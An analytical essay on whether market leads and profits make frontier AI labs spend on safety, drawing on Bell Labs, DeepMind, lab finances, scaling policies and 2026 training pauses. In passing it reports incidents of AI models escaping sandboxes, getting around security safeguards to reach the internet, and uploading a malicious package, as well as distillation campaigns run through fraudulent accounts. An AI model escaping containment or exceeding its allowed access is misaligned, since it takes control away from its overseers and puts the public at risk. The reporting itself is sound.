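AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, and scientists at its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T's local telephone companies paid the parent company a fee set as a share of their revenue, and part of the fee supported basic research. Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker, paid for much of the development work. Regulators set telephone charges to cover costs plus a reasonable return and generally accepted research as a cost, so telephone customers paid for Bell Labs through their bills.

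AT&T's regulated prices weaken Bell Labs as evidence of how a frontier lab would spend monopoly profits. If AT&T had cut research, regulators could have lowered telephone charges to match, and shareholders would have kept little of the saving. A frontier lab sets its own prices, so it would keep whatever it saved by cutting research.

The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. The two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly and Western Electric, but it had to stay out of most other businesses and license all its existing patents free of charge, even those unrelated to telephones.

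*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In the 2017 version, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase in follow-on inventions at 17% and traced it mainly to young and small companies. Free licences probably did little for rivals in telecommunications because Bell still bought its equipment from its own manufacturer.

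Monopoly profits paid for the research, but some of its value appeared only after the government ended AT&T's control over the results. AT&T kept its monopoly until 1984, and Bell Labs continued its research after the government opened the patents, producing the Unix operating system and the sensor that later made digital cameras possible. But AT&T gave up little by sharing, because the decree barred it from most of the markets where other firms used the patents. By contrast, a frontier lab that had to publish its best training methods would help its direct competitors.

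### The decline of corporate research

AT&T was one of several large companies with famous laboratories. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2019) lists Du Pont, IBM and Xerox as others, and notes that firms now rely much more on universities and start-ups for research. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that large companies moved away from science between 1980 and 2006, and that their scientists published less in a range of industries. They linked the change to globalisation and to firms concentrating on fewer lines of business. Both explanations fit the argument about protected profits, because foreign competition threatens a firm's future income and a narrower firm has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery.

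Universities have filled only part of the gap. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) argues that small firms and university technology offices cannot fully replace corporate laboratories, which combined many disciplines at the scale needed for hard technical problems. The newer division of labour may have produced more science but slowed its conversion into products. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) adds that patents now draw less on novel science, and that this decline is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research.

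A correlation over several decades can have many causes. The new system has also had successes. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) describes how university researchers did some of the basic work behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, start-ups developed key parts of the technology, and established drug companies such as Pfizer tested and produced the vaccines.

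AI safety research could divide in a similar way, with universities and non-profit groups doing the work that has no commercial return. Outsiders can study open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones. They have more trouble with questions that require training a frontier model from scratch or watching one during training. Somebody has to pay for the very large amounts of computing power this work needs, and the labs currently own or rent most of it.

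### DeepMind and the profits from search

DeepMind is the closest parallel to Bell Labs within AI. Google bought the London laboratory for £400 million in 2014, according to BNN Bloomberg. In 2018 DeepMind spent £398 million on staff alone and had revenue of £102.8 million. Even that revenue depended on its owner, for which it did work such as making data-centre cooling more efficient, according to Business Insider.

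| Year | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4m | £302.2m |
| 2018 | £102.8m | £470.2m |
| 2019 | £265.5m | £476.6m |

The three years of losses come to about £1.25 billion. Google lent DeepMind money to cover them and then waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan in 2019, as Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*. Few outside lenders would have done the same, but the 2019 loss was less than 2% of the profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most of that profit came from advertising, especially search advertising. From 2020 DeepMind reported profits, mainly because Alphabet's other businesses paid it far more for its work.

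This money supported research with wide benefits and no quick return. The best example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind released its predictions for free. Google's own AI researchers also published their work openly, including the 2017 design, called the transformer, that OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 threatened the search business that had paid for this research. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to develop new models faster. The Washington Post reported the following month that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish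 research and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

Google made these changes while Alphabet's annual profit was rising, from $60 billion in 2022 to $100 billion in 2024. By then it had become less confident that the profits would last, which suggests that its openness depended more on the durability of its margin than on the margin's size. Google may also have had other reasons, such as worries about misuse, and publishing less does not necessarily mean doing less safety research. But other labs can benefit from that research only if they can read the results.

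### What Anthropic and OpenAI can afford

DeepMind could draw on an older, very profitable business, but Anthropic and OpenAI have to fund research from AI revenue or investors' money. In early November 2026, Anthropic added third-quarter results to its share filing, including revenue of $17.0 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, above the 11% in the preliminary figures but below the second quarter's 19%. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and some charitable contributions. Including those costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

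Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation for the loss, which was $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Competition also reduced the margin. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or nearly 25% of the adjusted profit. Parekh (2026), an investment analyst who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, expects OpenAI to use the published margins to decide how far it can undercut Anthropic.

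Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* estimates that the share sale could raise a further $68.5 billion. But the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. According to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

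Anthropic's customers have not committed to matching purchases. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based sales. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay its computing suppliers, which would use up much of its cash. It therefore has less freedom to spend than its large cash balance suggests.

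OpenAI has filed confidentially for a public listing, so its figures come from the press. Ed Zitron, a technology writer, obtained its audited results for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's costs that year were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
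|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.14bn | $1.84 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $0.69bn | $0.04 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | $0.57bn | $0.03 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07bn | $20.92bn | $1.60 |

Anthropic looks far healthier than OpenAI, but the figures cover different periods, and Anthropic's losses in early 2025 were larger relative to revenue than OpenAI's were over the full year. OpenAI has also kept growing. According to Augment Pulse, The Information put OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at about $5.7 billion, against $4.7 billion for Anthropic. A frontier lab's finances can evidently change within a year, so today's margins are a poor guide to what it will be able to afford when a five- or ten-year research programme matures.

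None of these figures shows safety spending separately. Franzen lists Anthropic's largest costs for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, and $3.15 billion for personnel. Safety researchers' pay is presumably counted under personnel, and their experiments under computing. American accounting rules require companies to report total research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. A lab that wanted to publish a safety budget would also have to decide what to count. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but also helps make it a product that companies will buy. Without a shared definition, no comparable safety budgets exist, and outsiders cannot check whether the lab with better margins spends a larger share on safety.

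### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to set a safety budget in advance. In July 2023 it formed a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised that over the following four years it would give the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far (Fortune, 2024).

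About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the 20% of computing power and got far less, through the ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures that August, including that of co-founder John Schulman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the company, although OpenAI had originally announced it as computing power for the new team.

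The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Fortune's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 20% spread over all of them. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the company could keep it even as safety's share of the total became tiny. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units a year and its total then tripled annually. Twenty units a year would be 20% of the total in the first year but 0.7% in the fourth. If the pledge meant 20 units altogether, or 5 a year, the share would fall from 5% to 0.2%.

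OpenAI broke its promise to the team when it arguably had the longest lead of any lab so far, since competitors took about a year to match GPT-4. But it was also losing money and growing as fast as it could get chips. A technical lead without profits did not protect long-term safety research from the demands of the next product. The episode does not show whether a profitable leader would have kept the promise, but OpenAI could raise billions of dollars from investors, so it was probably not forced to break it.

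### Investors, capabilities and the purpose of research

Anthropic's history is evidence against the claim that long-term research needs monopoly profits. Its revenue was only $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, Parekh reports, but with investors' money its researchers published some of the best-known work on interpretability in those years. Investors were still funding such research in May 2026, when Anthropic said that new funding would support safety and interpretability research as well as more computing power and product growth, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

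But investors provide money because they expect profits later. If commoditization made those profits look unlikely, a loss-making lab could lose its funding within months, just when it had the strongest commercial reasons to cut corners. A lab with large profits could keep a research team going through a bad year in the markets. Outside capital can therefore replace current profits, but it is much less able to make up for poor expectations of future profits.

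Spare money may not go to safety. For example, a lab might have an extra $1 billion to spend on either capability research that would return $1.5 billion to it, or safety research that would be worth $5 billion to the world but only $0.8 billion to the lab. If the lab cares only about its owners' returns, it will choose capabilities. It would turn down the safety project even if it had money left over, because the project would return less than it costs. Profits raise safety spending mainly when a lab's leaders want to spend more on safety than commercial interest justifies and the owners let them.

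Anthropic has some room to do this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh shareholders' interests against a stated mission of developing AI responsibly, and its founders will keep voting control on most matters. But its planned spending is overwhelmingly on computing power, which can serve customers and train new models as well as support safety experiments. Mowshowitz concludes that the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this could put almost unlimited extra money into improving its AI rather than into safety.

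Long-term research can even make AI more dangerous. The transistor and AlphaFold show that monopoly profits can fund work of great public value, but nobody at Bell Labs or DeepMind pursued either to make AI safe. The transformer also came from long-term research and had widely shared benefits, and it started the current AI race. A lab with thirty years of secure profits might fund a new method for training models that learn continuously from experience. This would be the kind of ambitious science that monopolies get credit for, but it would leave safety researchers with a harder problem.

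## What frontier labs promised and did when ahead and when pressed

Secure profits leave a lab's leaders free to choose between safety and speed. Since 2023, the main frontier labs have published policies on what they intend to do before they build or release a dangerous model. Several of these policies allow exceptions depending on what competitors do, so they are direct evidence of how labs think their market position should affect restraint.

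### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and listed the security measures and safeguards required at each level. If Anthropic could build more powerful models faster than it could meet those requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The company expected to loosen its limits because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

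In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic gave itself more discretion to lower its safeguards. It could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, made an earlier exception the default. Anthropic now promises a delay only if it has a significant lead and judges the risk of catastrophe to be material. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else unless rivals have explicitly committed to hold back. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their policies depend on what competitors do.

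| Policy | What changes the lab's obligations | What the lab may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor | Loosen its limits, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | A rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Lower its safeguards, but acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
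| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some protections itself |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Anthropic has no significant lead | Continue without a delay |

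Suppose three labs are within weeks of each other and all are about to cross a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to stop until its safeguards were ready. Under version 2, it could have argued for continuing on the grounds that its rivals were about to cross anyway. Under version 3 it needs no such argument, because its promise to delay depends on having a significant lead, and no lab has one in a race this close. With the two best models a few points apart in late 2026, that promise may not apply.

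A firm following Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy would start in much the same way, by waiting while the follower catches up. But once the firms in their model are level, they wait for safety together. Version 3 commits Anthropic to nothing at that stage unless its rivals have made their own commitments. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Since labs keep their unreleased models secret, two evenly matched labs with the same policy could each honestly believe the other was close behind, and neither would delay.

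OpenAI's exception allows it to lower its safeguards only after a rival's release, which outsiders can see. OpenAI must also confirm that the danger has changed and that lowering its safeguards would not add meaningfully to the overall risk. Even with these conditions, the least careful lab can lead others to weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards were at 8 on a scale of 10 and a rival released a similar model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could consider anything above 3. Whether this would make the world more dangerous depends on the rival's model. OpenAI's strict safeguards would protect few people if anyone could download the rival's model, since misusers wouldn't need OpenAI's, but they would still protect many if the rival were a small company that could withdraw its model the next week.

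### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, argued for the change. In Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky thinks that labs know too little in advance to choose binding commitments wisely, so they should publish goals instead. Anthropic cited competition, saying that if other labs press ahead regardless, following the old principle blindly would not make the world safer. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that Anthropic had misjudged how much policy and coordination there would be by 2026. He thinks the new commitments still matter because they let third parties verify much more about the risks.

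Anthropic had gone first partly to get others to follow, and some of its policy spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into state law. Some labs also promised to stop, whatever their rivals did. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards, and Meta made a similar promise in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Such promises are easy to make while the danger is distant, but keeping them could mean losing the lead. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later added exceptions for competition, which is roughly what the race models would predict.

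Critics object more to how Anthropic employees had described the old policy than to the new one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to abandon them. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its traders put the probability near zero. The original policy allowed revisions, but Habryka argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. He still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it.

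Mowshowitz objects on more practical grounds that a lab can nearly always point to a rival that is behaving worse, so an exception for competition could excuse almost any risk. Such an exception may also make other labs less willing to make sacrifices themselves. Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice to itself.

At about the time Anthropic weakened its promise about future restraint, it was giving up revenue to limit how customers used its models. It had refused to let the government use them for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Mowshowitz concludes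 that a lab is more likely to take a particular stand today than to keep a promise to take one later.

### Testing time and releases at OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work and testing. No competitor had anything as good, and OpenAI seems to have used its lead to be cautious. During the same months it released ChatGPT, which was built on an older model and whose success surprised its own staff. The New York Times later reported that executives had hurried that release because they feared a rival would launch a chatbot first. OpenAI was therefore careful with its most capable model but quick to release a product built on an older one, even though its technical lead was the same.

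By April 2025 OpenAI had lost its lead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped a popular public ranking, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight reasoning model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released later that month. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a week could easily miss similar problems.

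OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, which could explain some of the reduction in testing time. Labs were also releasing models more often by then, and a small improvement on a familiar model may need less testing than a new generation. Still, the Financial Times' sources blamed competition, and this is the clearest case of a lab cutting its precautions as rivals caught up. The sources said testers had less time, but nobody has shown that this let a particular dangerous flaw through.

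Google also hurried, even though it was ahead. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental, but the public could already use the model.

OpenAI came under pressure again in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 beat its models on many benchmarks. In early December, Altman told employees in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. Google's managers had declared their own code red three years earlier, after the launch of ChatGPT.

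At the time, OpenAI was behind on technology but far ahead in users, with more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week. It still worried about losing technical leadership, perhaps because most of those people could easily switch to Gemini. Press accounts of the memo describe delays to other products, not cuts to safety work. The episode is good evidence that a close rival makes a lab hurry, but it does little to show that hurrying made the model less safe, since at least some of the extra effort came from delaying products that might have brought in new revenue.

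### Anthropic's limited releases

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed. By its own account, it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, when holding back did less to slow the field. Anthropic was ahead of every public chatbot but had almost no revenue, so it could not have been relying on profits protected from competition. By waiting, it may have lost the chatbot market to ChatGPT.

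In April 2026 Anthropic, now in a much stronger position, judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general sale. It gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to secure their software. Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* also reports that the company forecast that many other developers could have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards.

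The limit on general access lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. By Anthropic's own forecast, rivals would not catch up until December at the earliest, so competitors had not yet made the limit pointless when it ended. Anthropic may have ended it because the safeguards were ready or because it wanted the sales.

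Anthropic could afford the wait, since its revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second even though it kept its best model from most customers for much of that time. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, largely because it had focused early on business customers. The article warned that the lead could be fleeting, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

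This limited release is the best example of a lab with a lead and growing sales giving up revenue for safety. But it also brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity for its model's abilities, and a large model is expensive to serve when chips are scarce. By the third quarter Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was renting more at short notice. A shortage reduces the revenue a lab loses by limiting a release, because the lab can use the same chips to serve other customers.

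### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its training twice in the late summer of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) confirms that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates that incident to 20 September.

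OpenAI had no comfortable lead at the time, since GPT-6 Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best models. But it had an urgent reason to stop training, because its containment had just failed and it could expect a larger model to be harder to contain. A simple version of the theory would predict, from the lead alone, that OpenAI would keep training.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September, demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a training run frees chips for paying customers. If a lab is turning away $300 million of business a month and the freed chips could serve all of it, a month's pause brings in $300 million right away, which helps offset whatever the lab loses by releasing its next model a month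 late. A shortage alone would not explain why OpenAI tied both pauses to security failures, but it would have made the pauses easier to accept.

That month, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, but no joint pause followed. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, but Anthropic kept releasing models and planned to begin its next large training run in November.

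On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed that run until at least January. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would reduce revenue much sooner than a delay to pretraining.

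Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a little under half of the best closed models' 93-day lead over the best open-weight model in early December. It could be Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI, whose newest model was close behind in the rankings. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits, so its next model may arrive less than six weeks late.

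METR, which had access to Anthropic's data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old rate.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Its researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them.

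| How much faster research goes with the new model | Time lost by waiting 14 days |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days |
| 100% | 7.0 days |
| 400% | 11.2 days |

The rule therefore sets a lab back only slightly while each model speeds up research a little, but it sets the lab back more when one model makes the next much faster to build. That is also when pausing to examine the new model would be most useful. Two weeks may still be too short to find a hidden problem, because GPT-4's testers needed two months to discover some of its abilities.

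### What Anthropic's filing said about slowing down alone

Five weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had given investors a different impression in its October share filing. Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that the company would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did. However, a voluntary six-week delay is a small instance of slowing down alone. It also goes further than version 3 seems to require, since it is doubtful that Anthropic had a significant lead.

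There are several ways to reconcile the two. Companies write filings cautiously, and Anthropic may not have wanted to promise restraint that its shareholders could later hold it to. Its leaders may also regard six weeks as a demonstration and still refuse to slow down alone for a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's unilateral steps as evidence that it believes in the rules it wants for everyone, but still describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The company's competitive position had changed too. It had just had a difficult third quarter, in which Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI, but by the time of the essay its newest model was first in the rankings again.

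Anthropic also had far more money. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. It announced the delay eleven days after the sale, so publicity for the sale cannot explain the announcement, though having the money may have made the announcement easier. ABC News reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading cannot show why, but the rise counts against the fear that a listed lab will lose its shareholders as soon as it slows down.

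Liability is another possible motive. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. A company that cannot insure itself against an accident has a selfish reason to avoid one, and a newly listed company has more to lose. This helps explain why Anthropic, which had just seen OpenAI's containment fail twice, would delay without an incident of its own.

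OpenAI responded later the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Neither Lotz nor Gangwar reports a matching delay at any other lab.

Amodei believes that other labs follow a leading lab's example, in what the essay calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always become more interested in the practice. The effect is stronger when the lab is ahead, but Amodei concedes that a leading lab also speeds up the whole field. Recruiting may well spread practices that are easy to copy, as happened with safety frameworks.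 It has not yet led another lab to delay a training run, though OpenAI had already delayed one for its own reasons.

### How far a lead explains the record

Some of these episodes fit the idea that a lead makes a lab careful. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when it had no close rival and cut testing to days when it had several. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview when it was ahead in hacking ability and its sales were growing quickly. But OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT while it was ahead, and Google released the top-ranked model of March 2025 before it had published the safety details. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone when, in Mowshowitz's view, it was arguably in the lead. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without a clear lead.

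The pattern rests on about ten cases, nearly all from two companies, so reclassifying a single episode could change it. The companies also differ in ways other than their position in the race. Anthropic was founded to make AI development safer, and it showed restraint both in 2022, when it had no profits, and in 2026, when it did. If Anthropic is careful whether it is ahead or behind, its recent lead will look like a cause of caution even if it had no effect. Comparing one lab with itself over time avoids part of this problem, so the change in OpenAI's testing is more informative than a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI's leadership and testing methods changed along with its lead.

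The public learns about delays from the labs themselves, often in essays by their chief executives, but learns about shortened tests from leaks. A lab may never mention that it postponed a model for a month, and it has a strong reason not to disclose that it skipped a test. Labs that want to look responsible will therefore appear more careful than they are. This bias could be strongest for the leading labs, which get the most press attention and have the most to gain from a good reputation.

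Recent security failures predict the training pauses of 2026 better than labs' rankings do. OpenAI paused training after its own models escaped. Anthropic delayed its training run within months of those escapes and of one of its own models uploading a malicious package to a public software library. Such incidents give a lab reason to think that an extra month of care would lower the chance of ruin by more than it had assumed, and that reduction can justify a delay even when a rival is close behind.

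What Anthropic does in January will test its motives better than the original announcement did. When it announced the six-week delay, the company had the top-ranked model and $81 billion of new money, and it could estimate how much it would lose by waiting. If its safety work is unfinished in January and a rival has overtaken it, Anthropic would lose much more by extending the delay, and version 3 of its policy would not require it to do so.

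## How followers use a leader's safety work and wear away its lead

When a lab slows down, its rivals can catch up partly by using work the lab has already done. They can copy its capabilities, which shortens the lead it relies on to slow down safely. They can also use its published safety research, which makes their own models less dangerous. To some extent all labs share a reputation, because an accident at one can make customers and governments distrust the rest.

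### Why labs spend too little on safety research

Suppose a method for catching deceptive models costs 10 to develop and would be worth 6 to each of four labs. Its total value would be 24, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose 4, so none of them does. If the labs split the cost equally, each would pay 2.5 and gain 3.5. But each would gain more by using the method for free while the other three paid for it, so they may never agree to share the cost.

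A dominant lab has less of this problem. A lab with half the industry's business and half the benefit would gain 12, so it would pay the whole 10 itself, even though its rivals would get the other 12 for free. It would still turn down a method that cost 15, although the industry as a whole would gain from it.

If the method in the example also prevented 100 of harm to outsiders, each lab would still count only its own benefit of 6. Even 6 may be too high because, as Askell and colleagues point out, buyers who cannot judge how safe a complex model is will not pay extra for a safer one.

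Once a method exists, sharing it lowers the total risk. Suppose each of the four labs has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the method halves this chance.

| Who uses the method | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.8% |
| Only the lab that developed it | 6.8% |
| All four labs | 3.9% |

The developer has a selfish reason to publish its safety research if a catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all. With $200 billion of future profits at stake, the fall in the chance of catastrophe from 6.8% to 3.9% is worth almost $6 billion to it. A lab with a durable market position therefore gains more from publishing than a lab that expects to lose its profits soon.

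Two things can reduce this gain. A follower that needs fewer resources to make its models safe may use the rest to go faster, which brings back some of the risk. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so a lab that publishes it helps rivals build better products as well as safer ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT possible.

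### A shared reputation

If a model cannot do a task, customers can try a rival's model and see the difference. Serious safety failures are much rarer, so customers have trouble learning which lab is safer, and a bad failure may put them off AI altogether. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to help each other avoid accidents. They have less reason to share what they know about behaviour that customers see every day, such as refusals, because customers can switch from a model that refuses harmless requests to one that doesn't.

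The leader has the most to lose from other labs' accidents. Suppose an accident at a small lab costs the industry 100 in lost sales and stricter regulation, and each lab bears this cost in proportion to its market share. A leader with half the market loses 50, while the small lab, with 5% of the market, loses 5 plus any business its own customers withdraw and any damages the courts award. The small lab therefore has little reason to spend much on protecting the industry's reputation, because most of the benefit goes to other labs. It also benefits if the leader's good conduct persuades governments to trust the industry.

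### How capabilities reach followers

Followers can read a leader's papers, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer, or hire its staff. Staff can also leave to start their own lab, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Another method is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but in the 2026 dispute, American labs and officials say Chinese labs have distilled other companies' models on a huge scale without permission.

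In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the labs had responded publicly.

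In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Operators affiliated with the technology group Alibaba ran the largest, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the data to train its Qwen models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of the labs. The figures cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

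| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
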